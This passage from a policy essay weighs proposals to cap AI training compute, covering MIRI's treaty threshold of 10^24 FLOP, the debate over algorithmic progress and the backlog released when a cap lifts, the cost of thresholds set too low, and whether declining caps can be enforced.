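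Among new innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap on total research compute at that level might then slow progress. A cap would also have some effect if many of the best algorithms show their value only in large runs, because researchers would be likely to miss them. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, so the case for policing research is weaker. It is more sceptical of *AI 2040*, a plan that would raise the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice.

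Barnett and Forethought disagree less than they seem to, because Barnett counts innovations while Forethought weighs how much each one is worth at a given scale. Half of the innovations could still be discovered under a strict cap even if most of the gain were lost. The transformer is hard for both to explain, because it took little compute to discover and turned out to be the most valuable innovation of all.

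Under a cap, researchers build up a backlog of discoveries they can't use in large training runs. After two years of threefold annual gains, lifting the cap would let developers apply a ninefold improvement immediately, on top of any increase in compute. This is a serious objection to an expiry date that ends the limit all at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that the backlog makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevented, and that regulators can lift the limit gradually. A declining cap only partly addresses the problem, because the backlog still grows while the cap holds capability steady.

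### The cost of a cap set too low

MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its own cap of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a run costing about a million dollars, which many universities and small companies could otherwise afford. The cap is below the compute used for openly available models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty reduces the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

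MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The analogy is persuasive if stopping does little harm. Delaying a medical advance can do more harm than leaving a fish uncaught, because the fish stays in the sea and breeds, while people who would have benefited from the advance may die in the meantime. Still, society can usually train a useful model later, but may be unable to contain a dangerous one that already exists. That asymmetry justifies a P* well below the fisheries' 0.45. It does not show that 10^24 is the right cap, or that regulators should keep lowering it whatever the tests find.

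LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* objects to giving compute this much weight. It describes training compute as an imprecise guide to risk and would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues likewise treat lowering a threshold as a last resort, because it brings in many older models that pose little risk. A cap that applied only to new runs would avoid that problem. The objection that compute is an imprecise guide has no complete answer, but scrutiny after training comes too late if a model is dangerous as soon as it exists. MIRI defends compute limits mainly because a regulator can apply them before a run starts.

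A declining cap can fall only as far as regulators can enforce it. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to detect than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The treaty leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unregulated, and 16 H100s could finish a run of that size in about a week. A cap that starts at 10^24 and falls threefold a year would reach that level in a little over four years. By then regulators would need either a reliable estimate of the multiplier or some other way to limit what developers build.
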